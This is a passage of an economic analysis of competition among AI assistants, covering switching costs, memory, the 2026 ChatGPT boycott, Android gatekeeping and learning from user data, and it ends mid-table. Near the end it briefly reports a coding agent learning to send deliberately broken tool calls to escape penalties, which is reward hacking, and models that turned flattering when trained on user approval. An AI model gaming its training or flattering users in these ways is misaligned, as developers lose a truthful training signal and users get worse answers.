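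OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a router, a system that decides whether a request needs reasoning. Within days, the share of people using a reasoning model each day rose to 7% among free users and 24% among Plus subscribers.

The effort of switching can't explain much of the difference, because choosing a model took only a click or two. More likely, people never thought about the menu or didn't know what the choices meant. The models had names like o3 and o4-mini, which didn't show which was better at what. Even most Plus subscribers, who were paying partly for access to these models, didn't use them on a typical day.

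Some of the low use was probably sensible, however, because many questions don't need long reasoning and OpenAI limited how often people could use it. OpenAI was also raising the limits for Plus subscribers around the time of Altman's post, so the router may not have caused the whole increase in that group.

Many people seem to have been content with the old default of quick answers. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for people on its free and cheapest plans, who again got a fast model unless they asked for reasoning. A source told Wired that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. If so, some people disliked waiting more than they valued a better answer.

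A small group of users cared a lot about which model they used. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, and so many people complained that it brought the model back for paying subscribers within days. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users couldn't choose it, so the share among those who could was higher, about 2% if one user in twenty pays.

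People who sought out ChatGPT were therefore willing to let OpenAI choose the model for them. Making one deliberate choice doesn't seem to make people attentive to the next, and the same may be true of someone who installs ChatGPT but never changes what the phone's power button opens. Changing models is easier than changing assistants, because the person keeps the same app, account and past conversations.

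## What keeps people with one assistant, and what makes them leave?

Someone who leaves ChatGPT may lose what it has saved about their job, their family and how they like their answers. That could tie people to ChatGPT more closely than they were tied to a search engine.

So far, people's ties to a single assistant look fairly weak. Many people keep a second assistant, some pay for two, and in early 2026 a political dispute led many Americans to try a new one within days. There is much less evidence that people change their primary assistant, and the studies that ask people in detail why they stay are small.

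### Memory as a switching cost

Unlike the first chatbots, assistants now keep notes and draw on earlier conversations, so a person who has mentioned a nut allergy once shouldn't have to mention it again. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that this memory ties customers to a product more firmly than any earlier kind of software did. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that leaving also becomes emotionally harder when the memories are intimate. Neither paper measures these effects.

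In the Bing experiment, changing search engines had a one-time cost of about $2 of effort for a patient person. Signing up for a new assistant takes just as little effort, but its answers are worse until it has enough information about the user. Suppose a rival would be worth $1 more every two weeks if it had the same information as the old assistant, but lacking it costs the user $4 in the first two weeks, $2 in the next two, then $1, and so on, for a total of $8. Switching would then take about 16 weeks to pay off, compared with four weeks if the cost were $2. The cost also grows with use, since someone who has used an assistant for a year has more to lose than someone who started last week.

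Staying with an assistant because it remembers past conversations may not be inertia. If that memory improves its answers, a person who knows the alternatives well may still prefer it. But the advantage comes from that person's own history with the assistant, so a rival with a better model can still fail to attract them.

Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten people to keep a diary of their AI use for four days and then interviewed them. One, a wildlife photographer, used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it knew he was "crazy about birds", while Claude "would just think I'm a weirdo". He thought he could train Claude in a day but found the idea too annoying. Four of the ten sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because they didn't want to explain themselves again.

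The participants were all in their twenties, and six were graduate students. The researchers chose them because they regularly used at least two assistants. The study shows that this reluctance exists, but not how common it is. People who use only one assistant may feel it more strongly.

### Can people take their memories with them?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let people download their conversations. Users can also ask their old assistant to write down what it knows about them and paste the answer into the new one. Anthropic released a memory import feature in early 2026. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, an analysis for Sensor Tower, Lee (2026) mentions the feature in connection with a jump in Claude's subscription revenue but doesn't say how many people used it. None of the three companies seems to publish a figure either.

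A written summary can give a new assistant plain facts, such as an allergy or a job title, but it will leave out most of a year's conversations. A downloaded archive is more complete but of little use unless the new assistant can search it. The user also has to reconnect their email and calendar.

People also like an assistant for how it does a task, apart from what it remembers about them. The photographer could have told Claude about his love of birds in one line, so he may have overestimated the trouble of doing so. But he also liked that Gemini identified birds as a birdwatcher would, by checking the beak and shin feathers first, and he couldn't have transferred that to Claude in a file.

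*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, will soon do most of the work of switching between services. A company could then keep customers only if they had information there that they couldn't export, or if other people refused to move with them. The second obstacle hardly applies to a personal assistant, because someone who leaves ChatGPT doesn't lose touch with their friends, as they might by leaving WhatsApp. If the argument is right, an assistant's memory will keep people from leaving only to the extent that providers restrict what they can take with them.

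### Habits and first impressions

People also get used to a particular assistant and learn how to phrase requests for it. Three participants in Pyo and colleagues' study sometimes blamed themselves for a bad answer and rewrote the request. One compared complaining after a lazy prompt to a bad driver blaming a Tesla. Rewriting often works, but someone who always rewrites may never find out that another assistant would have understood the first version.

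Zou asked people how much various reasons mattered in their choice of assistant. People who mainly used Claude rated habit 3.3 out of 5, the lowest for any assistant, and how well the assistant suited them 4.0, the highest. Even that habit score is above the middle of the scale, so habit seems to matter somewhat to users of every assistant, though people may not be good judges of their own habits.

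A smaller survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), suggests that the first assistant people use has a lasting influence. Its main results come from 237 people who answered in late 2025, recruited through Reddit forums about AI and productivity and through professional networks. Most used AI daily, and software developers were the largest group. Many people skipped questions, so some results rest on a few dozen answers or fewer.

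| Assistant | Used it in the past six months | Switched to it from another main assistant | Of those, came from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67% | 12 | – |
| Gemini | 48% | 21 | 18 |
| Claude | 25% | 14 | 11 |
| Grok | 15% | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral | 13% | 8 | 6 |

Most of those who switched had left ChatGPT, though half of those who switched to DeepSeek came from Claude or Gemini. The departures from ChatGPT don't show that people were especially unhappy with it, because most had probably started there. It was the first assistant for 100 of the 139 people who rated it.

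Opening a second assistant is much easier than giving up the first, so using several doesn't show that switching is easy. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since 82% of people used two or more assistants and anyone can open another browser tab, but they didn't measure those costs. In Zou's survey, most people had tried a second assistant, but fewer than half regularly divided their tasks between assistants.

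The 100 people who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction at 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had come to it after another assistant rated theirs at 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people get attached to whatever they use first. That may be part of the reason, but some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, and so never rated it. Some of the 39 probably still preferred their first assistant and used ChatGPT as a backup. Both would widen the gap even if first impressions had no effect.

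The same survey suggests that memory wasn't yet keeping many people with one assistant in late 2025. When Awan and colleagues asked people which feature they most wanted, 19 of 159 answers named long-term memory across conversations, more than any other feature except image and video generation.

### Subscriptions, connected apps and employers

People who pay for one assistant might stay with it because paying for a second seems wasteful, but most people don't pay for any. About a third of the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey had a paid plan, and the true share is probably lower. Sensor Tower estimates that only 13% of Anthropic's users pay, the highest rate among the major assistants, according to Tech Newsday.

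Many people who do pay for an assistant pay more than one company. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) uses emailed receipts from 17,130 Americans with one of Google's paid AI plans. In the first half of 2026, 24.5% of them also paid for Claude. Some may have been switching services, but a subscription doesn't stop people from trying rivals.

The same firm followed people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Of the 40,857 who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later, according to YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*. Of the 2,439 who paid for both, 67.5% still paid for both six months later, 24.7% paid only for Claude, 5.0% only for ChatGPT and about 3% for neither.

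This is the best available evidence of a lasting change, at least among people who pay. These subscribers had used both assistants, and those who kept just one were about five times as likely to keep Claude as ChatGPT. But people who add a second subscription may already be unhappy with the first, so the figures don't show that trying Claude makes a typical ChatGPT subscriber leave. YipitData also warns that it may miss some ChatGPT cancellations, so the number who left ChatGPT may be higher.

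People may keep a subscription simply because they are satisfied with it. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would take a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. People often find it easier to say they would cancel than to do it, so the real losses would probably be smaller.

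Some people use the assistant their employer or school chose. In Zou's survey, only 28% of paid Copilot plans were personal, compared with 79% for ChatGPT, and employers or schools provided the rest. The Information reports that Google began including Gemini in its office software by default, with a small price increase, which could encourage businesses to cancel ChatGPT or Claude. Employees can't reverse their employer's decision, but they can still use a different assistant at home.

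There is little evidence on whether connected apps, such as email and calendars, keep ordinary users from switching assistants. Switching is more obviously difficult for software developers, because they build up prompts, tests and links to other programs that suit a particular model. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one connection, removes much of this difficulty.

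Even there, closed models, which only their makers or licensed partners can run, handled about 80% of the text between May and September 2025. Open models, which anyone can download, cost much less and performed about 90% as well, according to a study cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US companies handled only 23% of the text. Total use of those models was still rising, so developers seem to have sent much of their new work elsewhere without abandoning the models they already used.

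### Attachment to a particular model

Some people are more attached to a particular model than to the company that makes it, as the protests over GPT-4o in August 2025 showed. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compares the protests to a mock funeral that fans had recently held for Claude 3, an older Anthropic model, which included a ritual to bring it back. Platformer argues that AI companies should now expect such reactions.

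This attachment keeps people with a provider only as long as the provider offers the model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, these users lost their reason to stay, but they couldn't get the same model from Google or Anthropic, so demanding its return made more sense than leaving. Visits to ChatGPT's website remained fairly steady in the following months, with no sign of a mass departure. Attachment to GPT-4o can't explain why most people stayed, because very few users still chose it by January 2026.

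### The departures of February 2026

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a contract with the US Defense Department after refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The department had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, but many people still thought OpenAI had given in. Calls to "QuitGPT" spread online, and by Saturday Claude was the top free app in Apple's US App Store.

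The table shows Sensor Tower's estimates for the US, as Lee reports them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | +295% on the previous day |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February to 3 March | +200% on the previous 30 days |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | +51% on the previous day |
| Visits to ChatGPT's website, 1 March | −17% on a week earlier |
| People using the ChatGPT app each day, about 1 March | −2% on a week earlier |

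The 295% rise in uninstalls started from a low base, because few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in a thousand usually does, the rise would bring that to about four in a thousand. The number of people using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% from Friday to Saturday, but much of that was probably due to the weekend, since Saturday's number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, the number rose by 3% on Monday.

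Claude could also grow quickly without ChatGPT losing many users. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calculates that 10 million people would be about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Claude kept the users it gained, or replaced those who left. Its share of visits to chatbot websites rose from 2.2% to 6.0% in one month in early 2026, according to The Decoder, and had reached 11.7% by October. Anthropic said its free users had grown by more than 60% since January and its paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026, according to Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* By May, Claude was nearly as good as ChatGPT at keeping its users, according to Sensor Tower. This was despite a brief outage on 2 March that affected some new users, amid what Anthropic called "unprecedented"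 demand, according to *A ChatGPT boycott push has sent Anthropic’s Claude soaring* (2026).

The dispute doesn't account for all of this growth. Claude had already climbed most of the way up the App Store rankings from 124th place in late January. ChatGPT's share of Americans using chatbot apps each day was also falling before the boycott, from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, or about 2.5 percentage points a month. Apptopia put it at 38% in April. If the figures are comparable, ChatGPT lost share no faster after the agreement than before it.

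The boycott therefore seems to have persuaded many people to try Claude but few to give up ChatGPT. In Zou's survey that June, 34% of AI users had used Claude in the past month, but it was the primary assistant for only 7%. The survey had no earlier round, so we can't tell how many of that 7% switched because of the dispute.

Even so, the episode shows how easily news can get people to try a different assistant. Allcott and colleagues had to pay Google users to try Bing. Claude was free and well publicised, and the dispute gave people a reason to try it that was unrelated to the quality of its answers.

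### What happens when an assistant is unavailable?

An outage or a ban affects all of an assistant's users, including those who are content and would never look for another. In principle, this makes it a good way to find out where they would go, but there is little data.

When ChatGPT had a worldwide outage on 10 June 2025, searches for DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025). People clearly thought of alternatives, but the searches don't show whether they used one or kept using it once ChatGPT was working again.

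A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the activity of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell 6.4% during the ban and returned to normal afterwards.

This suggests that many of them had no good substitute, but it is weak evidence about switching. Bonabi and colleagues say that no other general assistant was available in the three countries at the time, but they don't mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had started admitting people from a waiting list that February.

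Bonabi and colleagues did check whether programmers turned to GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code. Copilot fully supported only some programming languages, so if people had switched to it, their output should have fallen less in those languages. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in supported languages and by 8.5% on the others. The estimates are too imprecise to tell these two figures apart, so the researchers see no evidence of substantial switching. But the estimated drop was smaller in the supported languages, as it would be if people had switched, so some programmers may have switched.

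Anthropic withdrew its new model, Claude Fable 5, on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because of a US export-control order, and restored it at the start of July. Many rival models were available at the time, and *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked developers' use of them on OpenRouter.

| Week in June | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
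| 2–8 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 0% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 6.7% |

According to the post, Z.ai, a Chinese company, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released a cheap and capable new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, and would probably have gained users anyway. DeepSeek and Google also lost share, though their models hadn't been withdrawn.

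Anthropic's share was only 1.5 percentage points lower than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Because OpenRouter as a whole was growing, the amount of text sent to Anthropic's models still rose by about a fifth. Developers could also switch to Anthropic's older models, which were still available. The figures show how quickly developers will take up a good new model, but not where Fable 5's users went.

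### Are assistants experience goods?

In Zou's survey, trust in Claude was 76% among users and 41% among non-users. This gap could mean that people come to think better of assistants by using them, as they do with Bing. But it could also arise entirely because people who already trust Claude are more likely to start using it.

The gap in trust between people who use Claude and people who don't is weak evidence that people learn to trust it through use. About 43% of the people who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. Together with the trust figures, this implies that roughly 56% of everyone who had heard of Claude trusted it. Even if using Claude never changed anyone's mind, the survey would give the same result as long as 58% of the people who trusted Claude used it, compared with 23% of the people who didn't trust it. People who trust an assistant could easily be two and a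 half times as likely to use it.

The interviews give better evidence that experience matters, though only for a few people. One of Pyo and colleagues' participants found ChatGPT's writing showy and Claude's calm and clear when she first compared them, and had trusted Claude for writing ever since. Others relied on what they had heard. One followed AI researchers' opinions on LinkedIn, and another switched whenever a new model scored higher on a coding test. In Awan and colleagues' survey, DeepSeek's users gave word of mouth as their most important reason for choosing it. Assistants get far more publicity than search engines, so people may learn more about them before trying them.

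People can judge an assistant's tone and speed within minutes of using it, but a false answer may look just as convincing as a true one. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't fully judge its quality even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. For factual questions, an assistant is partly a credence good. Invented facts and sources were the most common complaint in Awan and colleagues' survey, so people do catch some errors, but complaints don't include the errors people miss.

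People who try several assistants may therefore learn which one they like best without learning which is most accurate. Four of Pyo and colleagues' ten participants tried to deal with this by checking one assistant's answers against another's. This checking gives people a reason to keep a second assistant even if they never intend to leave the first.

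## Could one provider come to dominate assistants as Google dominates search?

The market for AI assistants could tip, meaning that it could pass a point after which it moves towards one dominant provider on its own. It looks open now because ChatGPT has lost share since 2025 and many people keep a second assistant, but search also looked open when Google still had Yahoo to compete with.

Suppose an assistant gains 100 users and learns enough from them to attract another 50. Those 50 bring in 25 more, and so on, until growth levels off at 200. If the first 100 had brought in 110, growth would have continued until the assistant had taken nearly all of its rivals' users. In Hovenkamp's model of search, the market tips to one engine when η, how much an engine improves as it gains users, is at least as large as *t*, how far people's tastes differ. When η is smaller than *t*, an early lead grows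 but then levels off.

A provider can therefore come to dominate through a strong feedback loop or a head start so large that it hardly needs one. The best-developed argument that Google could dominate assistants with Gemini relies on both.

### One phone per person

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, starts from the fact that most people carry only one phone. Any company offering them an assistant has to reach them on that phone, and Google or Apple controls what apps can do on nearly every phone. Google can therefore give Gemini abilities that it withholds from ChatGPT and Claude. More people then use Gemini, and Google improves it by learning from what they do, while rivals lose the users they would have learned from. Google may also find it easier than its rivals to cover the costs until assistants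 make money.

Scott Morton accepts that competition is arguably stronger now than when Google signed its first exclusive contracts in search. But because AI develops so quickly, she thinks the market could tip long before a US antitrust case could finish.

Because people have one phone, Google and Apple have power over the companies that make assistants. But a phone can easily hold several assistants, so people aren't limited to one. They would be limited to one only if rival apps worked noticeably worse than the phone maker's own.

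### Replying to a message, with Gemini and without

On Android they often do. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open these functions to rivals in the EU. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains the decision, sorts 11 Android features into four kinds: invocation, context, actions and resources. Suppose you are cooking when your partner messages to ask which flight you are on.

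Invocation is how you call the assistant. You say "Hey Google" and Gemini answers, even if the screen is off, because a dedicated chip always listens for those words. Google has not let other companies' apps use that chip, so to ask Claude, you would normally have to unlock the phone and open the app.

Context is what the assistant can find out without being told. Gemini can read the message on the screen and look up the flight number in your email. It gets some of its context from AppSearch, which gathers data from the phone's apps in one place. According to Scott Morton, only the default assistant can use AppSearch, so a rival would have to replace Gemini as the default to get access. With a rival that isn't the default, you have to paste in the message and the booking yourself, unless you have already connected your email account to it.

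Gemini can then send the reply using commands that the messaging app offers to assistants. If an app offers none, Gemini can operate it in a separate window, tapping the buttons as a person would. A rival can write an equally good reply, but you have to copy it into the messaging app and press send.

Resources are the computing power and software that all of this needs. A small model on the phone can draft the reply quickly without an internet connection, and Gemini can keep working in the background while you look at a recipe. Scott Morton writes that Google reserves for itself the service that runs its on-device models, but the Commission says that other companies can already use those models and that its decision guarantees those companies equal performance. This is probably the least serious of the four barriers.

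The other three also aren't equally closed on every phone. Samsung lets people call Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex", and most Android owners can make another assistant the default. The Commission itself describes these features as "almost exclusively" available to Gemini.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, argues that a gap at any one stage would make fair competition unrealistic. A task that needs all four stages fails if any of them fails, so a rival that managed each stage nine times out of ten would complete about 66% of such tasks (0.9⁴), and one that always failed at a single stage would complete none. This doesn't apply to tasks such as getting help with a cover letter on a laptop, which need none of the four stages.

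### Why this differs from a search default

Being preset only makes a search engine the first one people use. If someone changes Safari's default from Google to Bing, they get the same Bing as everyone else, and it works as well in the search bar as Google did. But when someone replaces Gemini with Claude on an Android phone, Claude can do less than it could if Google opened the phone's functions to it.

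The model from the Bing experiment makes the difference clearer. There, an attentive person leaves the default if the alternative seems better to them (*q* + *x*) by more than the cost of switching. Closed functions add a new term:

*q* + *x* − *kc* > σ(1 − δ)

Here *k* is the fraction of a person's requests that need the phone's functions, and *c* is the value the person would lose if every request needed them. *k* is close to zero for the laptop user and may be close to one for someone who mostly asks for directions, timers and messages.

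A choice screen can draw people's attention to a rival and save them the effort of finding a setting, but it does not change *kc*. Experience may not help either. People thought better of Bing after using it for two weeks, but two weeks with a handicapped assistant could convince them that it really is worse. The handicap might not have to be large. In the Bing experiment, a 21-cent change in Bing's perceived value was enough to move about a fifth of Google users. There is no such estimate for assistants, and no good public figure for *k*.

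In Hovenkamp's terms, closed functions give Gemini a head start but don't strengthen the feedback loop. Google could therefore dominate phone tasks without the market tipping, and opening the functions later would undo much of that advantage. If the market had already tipped, opening them might come too late.

Even complete success on phones would not give Google a position like the one it has in search, because Apple favours Siri. About 60% of European mobile users have Android phones, according to the Commission, and nearly all the others have iPhones. If everyone used only the phone maker's own assistant, the concentration index would be 60² + 40² = 5,200, compared with at least 8,100 for search. Scott Morton worries that Apple's agreement to build its models on Gemini could close the iPhone to rivals as well. She wants the Commission to investigate, though she concedes outsiders know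 too little about the contract to judge it. If she is right, Google would supply models for both leading assistants, but people who preferred Siri would still be Apple's customers.

### Can rivals keep up?

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that no AI company can stay far enough ahead to shut out the others. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million, roughly what GPT-4 cost, would cost $12.5 million two years later. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a company can come close to the best model's performance for much less money. Goldstein and Salib put the makers of open models about six months behind.

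This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will monopolise models. It doesn't address Scott Morton's argument, because a cheap and excellent model still can't read the message on your screen. Both arguments could be right, since Goldstein and Salib write only about the market for models and deliberately leave out what happens when the same company also controls another layer, such as the phone.

Money is less of an obstacle for Google's rivals than one might expect. According to Goldstein and Salib's sources, OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 and Anthropic raised $30 billion. But Goldstein and Salib also note that the leading AI companies operate at a significant loss, so OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors' continued funding to compete with Google, which had more than $400 billion in revenue last year.

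Some rivals also depend on Google itself. The American Economic Liberties Project points out that Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips. It also says that Anthropic and Meta have retreated from competing for consumers, though in Anthropic's case this is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in visits to Claude. Anthropic's dependence on Google is a more serious concern, because Google could in principle raise the price of something Claude needs, although that would put pressure on one of Google's largest customers.

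### Different leaders for different tasks

If people want different things from an assistant, *t* is large and the market is less likely to tip to one provider. In search, Google leads in most subjects, so specialisation didn't prevent its dominance. In AI, the leader varies more from one use to another. Anthropic has 54% of the roughly $4 billion that companies spend on AI for software development, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026).

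The same paper describes Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers and at first used only OpenAI's models. In 2025 Harvey tested more models on legal work and found seven that beat its original system, including three from companies other than OpenAI. Gemini was best at drafting and an OpenAI model at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now sends each task to whichever company's model suits it. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), which opposes broad regulation, argues similarly that a company can lead in general chat but lose in legal research or customer service.

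Unlike Harvey, most people don't have engineers and a set of test cases. Someone who wants to reply to a message is unlikely to compare seven models first. Specialisation probably protects competition much better among assistants for programmers and lawyers than among those used for quick requests on a phone, where Google's advantage is greatest.

### The falling leader and the argument from quality

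ChatGPT's loss of share is good evidence that the market hasn't tipped towards ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence against Scott Morton's view, because much of that share went to Gemini, the assistant she expects to win. The fall in Gemini's share of web visits between July and October 2026 is more reassuring, although web visits are a poor guide to what happens when people hold down a button on their phone.

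Leaders in AI have also changed before. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) recall in *Contested Ground* that Google looked like the clear leader in the 2010s. It owned the research company DeepMind, and its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI overtook it. This history isn't in dispute, though three of the four authors have advised technology companies on antitrust, including Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI, and Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

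Google defends its position in search by saying that people choose it for its quality, and Gemini did gain users as its models improved. But this defence is harder to make for assistants, because Gemini is good on an Android phone partly as a result of Google letting it do things other assistants can't. If people prefer Gemini mainly for its answers, Google should lose few users by opening those functions to other assistants.

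### Will people go on using several assistants?

Many businesses use more than one model. In a survey by Asoni and colleagues, 80.4% of organisations that answered the question used models from more than one company or several different models, and 38.4% used at least four. Only 0.5% of the people on the mailing list took part, and many of those who did were senior managers with an interest in technology. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, which draws on surveys of 100 companies, reports that the share of very large companies using at least three families of models rose from 68% in May 2025 to 81% in January 2026. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that four popular apps that use language models each used their own mix of models.

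Consumers are less likely than companies to use several providers. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT users visited a competitor during most of 2025, and that only 9% of consumers paid for more than one AI subscription. Newer figures are higher, from 14% of American app users to 43% in Zou's survey, though they measure different things. Still, companies' use of several suppliers is a poor guide to how consumers behave.

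Some multihoming may also be temporary. Awan and colleagues found that among 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a correlation of −0.39). The researchers suggest that these users may be looking for something better. If so, they might settle on one assistant when they find it. The pattern didn't clearly appear among users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

So far, using a second assistant has taken almost no extra effort, because people mostly type in a question and read the answer. That changes when an assistant acts for them. To manage someone's calendar and answer their messages, an assistant needs standing access to both. Anyone using two assistants would have to set up that access twice and trust two companies with their private life. The assistants' actions can also conflict, for instance if both try to reschedule the same dentist's appointment.

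A person keeps the second assistant if it is enough better at some tasks to justify this trouble. It often will be for writing and research, since those tasks need little access. For errands on the phone, the difference between two good assistants may be too small to justify it. People may therefore talk to several assistants but let only one run errands for them.

This is a guess, since few people yet rely on an assistant for much of their daily life. The way phones work could make it false. If people can grant access for a single task, using a second assistant becomes easier. The Commission's decision also requires Google to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, though not until 2028. AppSearch is currently reserved for the default assistant, which encourages people to use only one.

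### How much do assistants learn from their users?

Scott Morton's feedback loop depends on user data being valuable, but Goldstein and Salib think this data hardly matters any more. Companies now improve their best models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work, and engineers can create these problems without users. Goldstein and Salib add that too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began flattering users.

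But companies also use reinforcement learning on their users' behaviour, and several have published results.

| Product | What the company learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's code completion | The code people ended up with | Accepted suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7% |
| Cursor's code completion | Whether people accepted suggestions | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate |
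| Cursor's coding agent | How people responded to its edits | 2.3% more edits kept, 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies |
| Meta's chat characters | Real conversations, annotators' ratings and user reactions | 7 of 8 new versions raised engagement |
| Meta AI | Heart reactions to answers | 28% more hearts, with some loss of helpfulness and safety |

The Tencent result comes from *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026). When their tool suggests code, the programmer may accept it, change it or write something else. Once the programmer has moved on, the system treats the finished code as the answer it should have given. The researchers trained a small model on 50,000 such examples. Its acceptance rate also rose outside Tencent, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

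Dong and colleagues' own numbers suggest that a small company could collect enough of this kind of data, although they call it a "strategic moat". Their tool had a little over 10,000 daily users, who each sent about 273 requests a day, or about 2.7 million in total. The 50,000 examples equal less than 2% of one day's traffic, so a small company could still collect enough even though filtering discards many requests. The acceptance rate inside Tencent also rose over five months while the number of examples stayed fixed, because the examples were better chosen and cleaned.

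Cursor, which makes a code editor, raised the acceptance rate of its suggestions by 28%, partly by training its model to make 21% fewer of them. If the 28% increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The change is still useful, since bad suggestions are annoying.

For Cursor's coding agent, size seems to matter more. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after collecting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users. They need large batches because the signal is so noisy. The model also learned to cheat by sometimes sending deliberately broken requests to tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those cases instead of penalising them.

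General chat gives an even fainter signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people gave a heart to about one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages. The researchers trained on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. If each heart came from a different message, collecting them took about 100 million messages, which few start-ups could match. The version that earned the most hearts became bubblier and somewhat less helpful, and training too hard for hearts could produce endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

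Meta's researchers had a similar problem with the characters people can chat with on Instagram and WhatsApp. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found user reactions so noisy that they relied mainly on trained annotators, who judged answers in real and staged conversations. One new version scored unusually well on the model trained on user traffic, but people then had slightly less involved conversations with it. Engagement is also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may talk longer to a character that flatters them.

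Some evidence suggests that training on user conversations can improve more than an assistant's charm. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains on reasoning and other tasks after training on past conversations. The researchers expect much larger gains from a system that keeps learning while people use it, but they haven't yet shown this. Companies also don't use much of the feedback they could collect, partly because they lack common standards, according to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study carried out with eBay.

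#### Do the gains diminish?

In search, Bing would gain little from having as much data as Google. For assistants, Dong and colleagues' study is the only one of these with a published curve of performance against amount of data. Their model kept improving, with some exceptions, as they increased the data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. They conclude that there is no plateau and that more data will keep helping.

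That doesn't rule out diminishing returns. Suppose quality follows

*Q* = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n*)

where *n* is the amount of data and *b* is the gain from each doubling. Quality then never stops rising, but each gain takes twice as much data as the last. Going from 30,000 to 200,000 is fewer than three doublings, too few to tell this curve from one that would give a large company a decisive lead.

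If the formula holds, the leader's advantage depends on how many times more data it has. In May 2026 ChatGPT had about 4.5 times as many monthly users as Claude, which is 2.2 doublings. Claude would be behind by 2.2*b*, and the gap would stay the same if both grew tenfold. Nobody outside the companies knows *b* for a general assistant. It can't be very large for every kind of task, because Claude became a leading tool for programmers when it had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. But programmers give unusually good feedback, and Claude had many of them, so the kind of data may matter more than the amount.

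Closed device functions could make that kind of data scarcer for rivals. When Gemini sends a reply for someone, Google could in principle learn whether the person changed the draft first, the same signal that worked so well for Tencent. If the person copies a draft out of Claude's app and edits it elsewhere, Anthropic never sees the final version. Asoni and colleagues found the data loop weaker for AI than for search, but they warn that it could strengthen as assistants come to rely on personal data.

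### Search and assistants compared

The last column grades the evidence, first for search and then for assistants. "Strong" means an experiment or several independent sources that agree, "moderate" means direct evidence with serious gaps, and "weak" means mainly reasoning or small samples.

| Cause of concentration | Search | Assistants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
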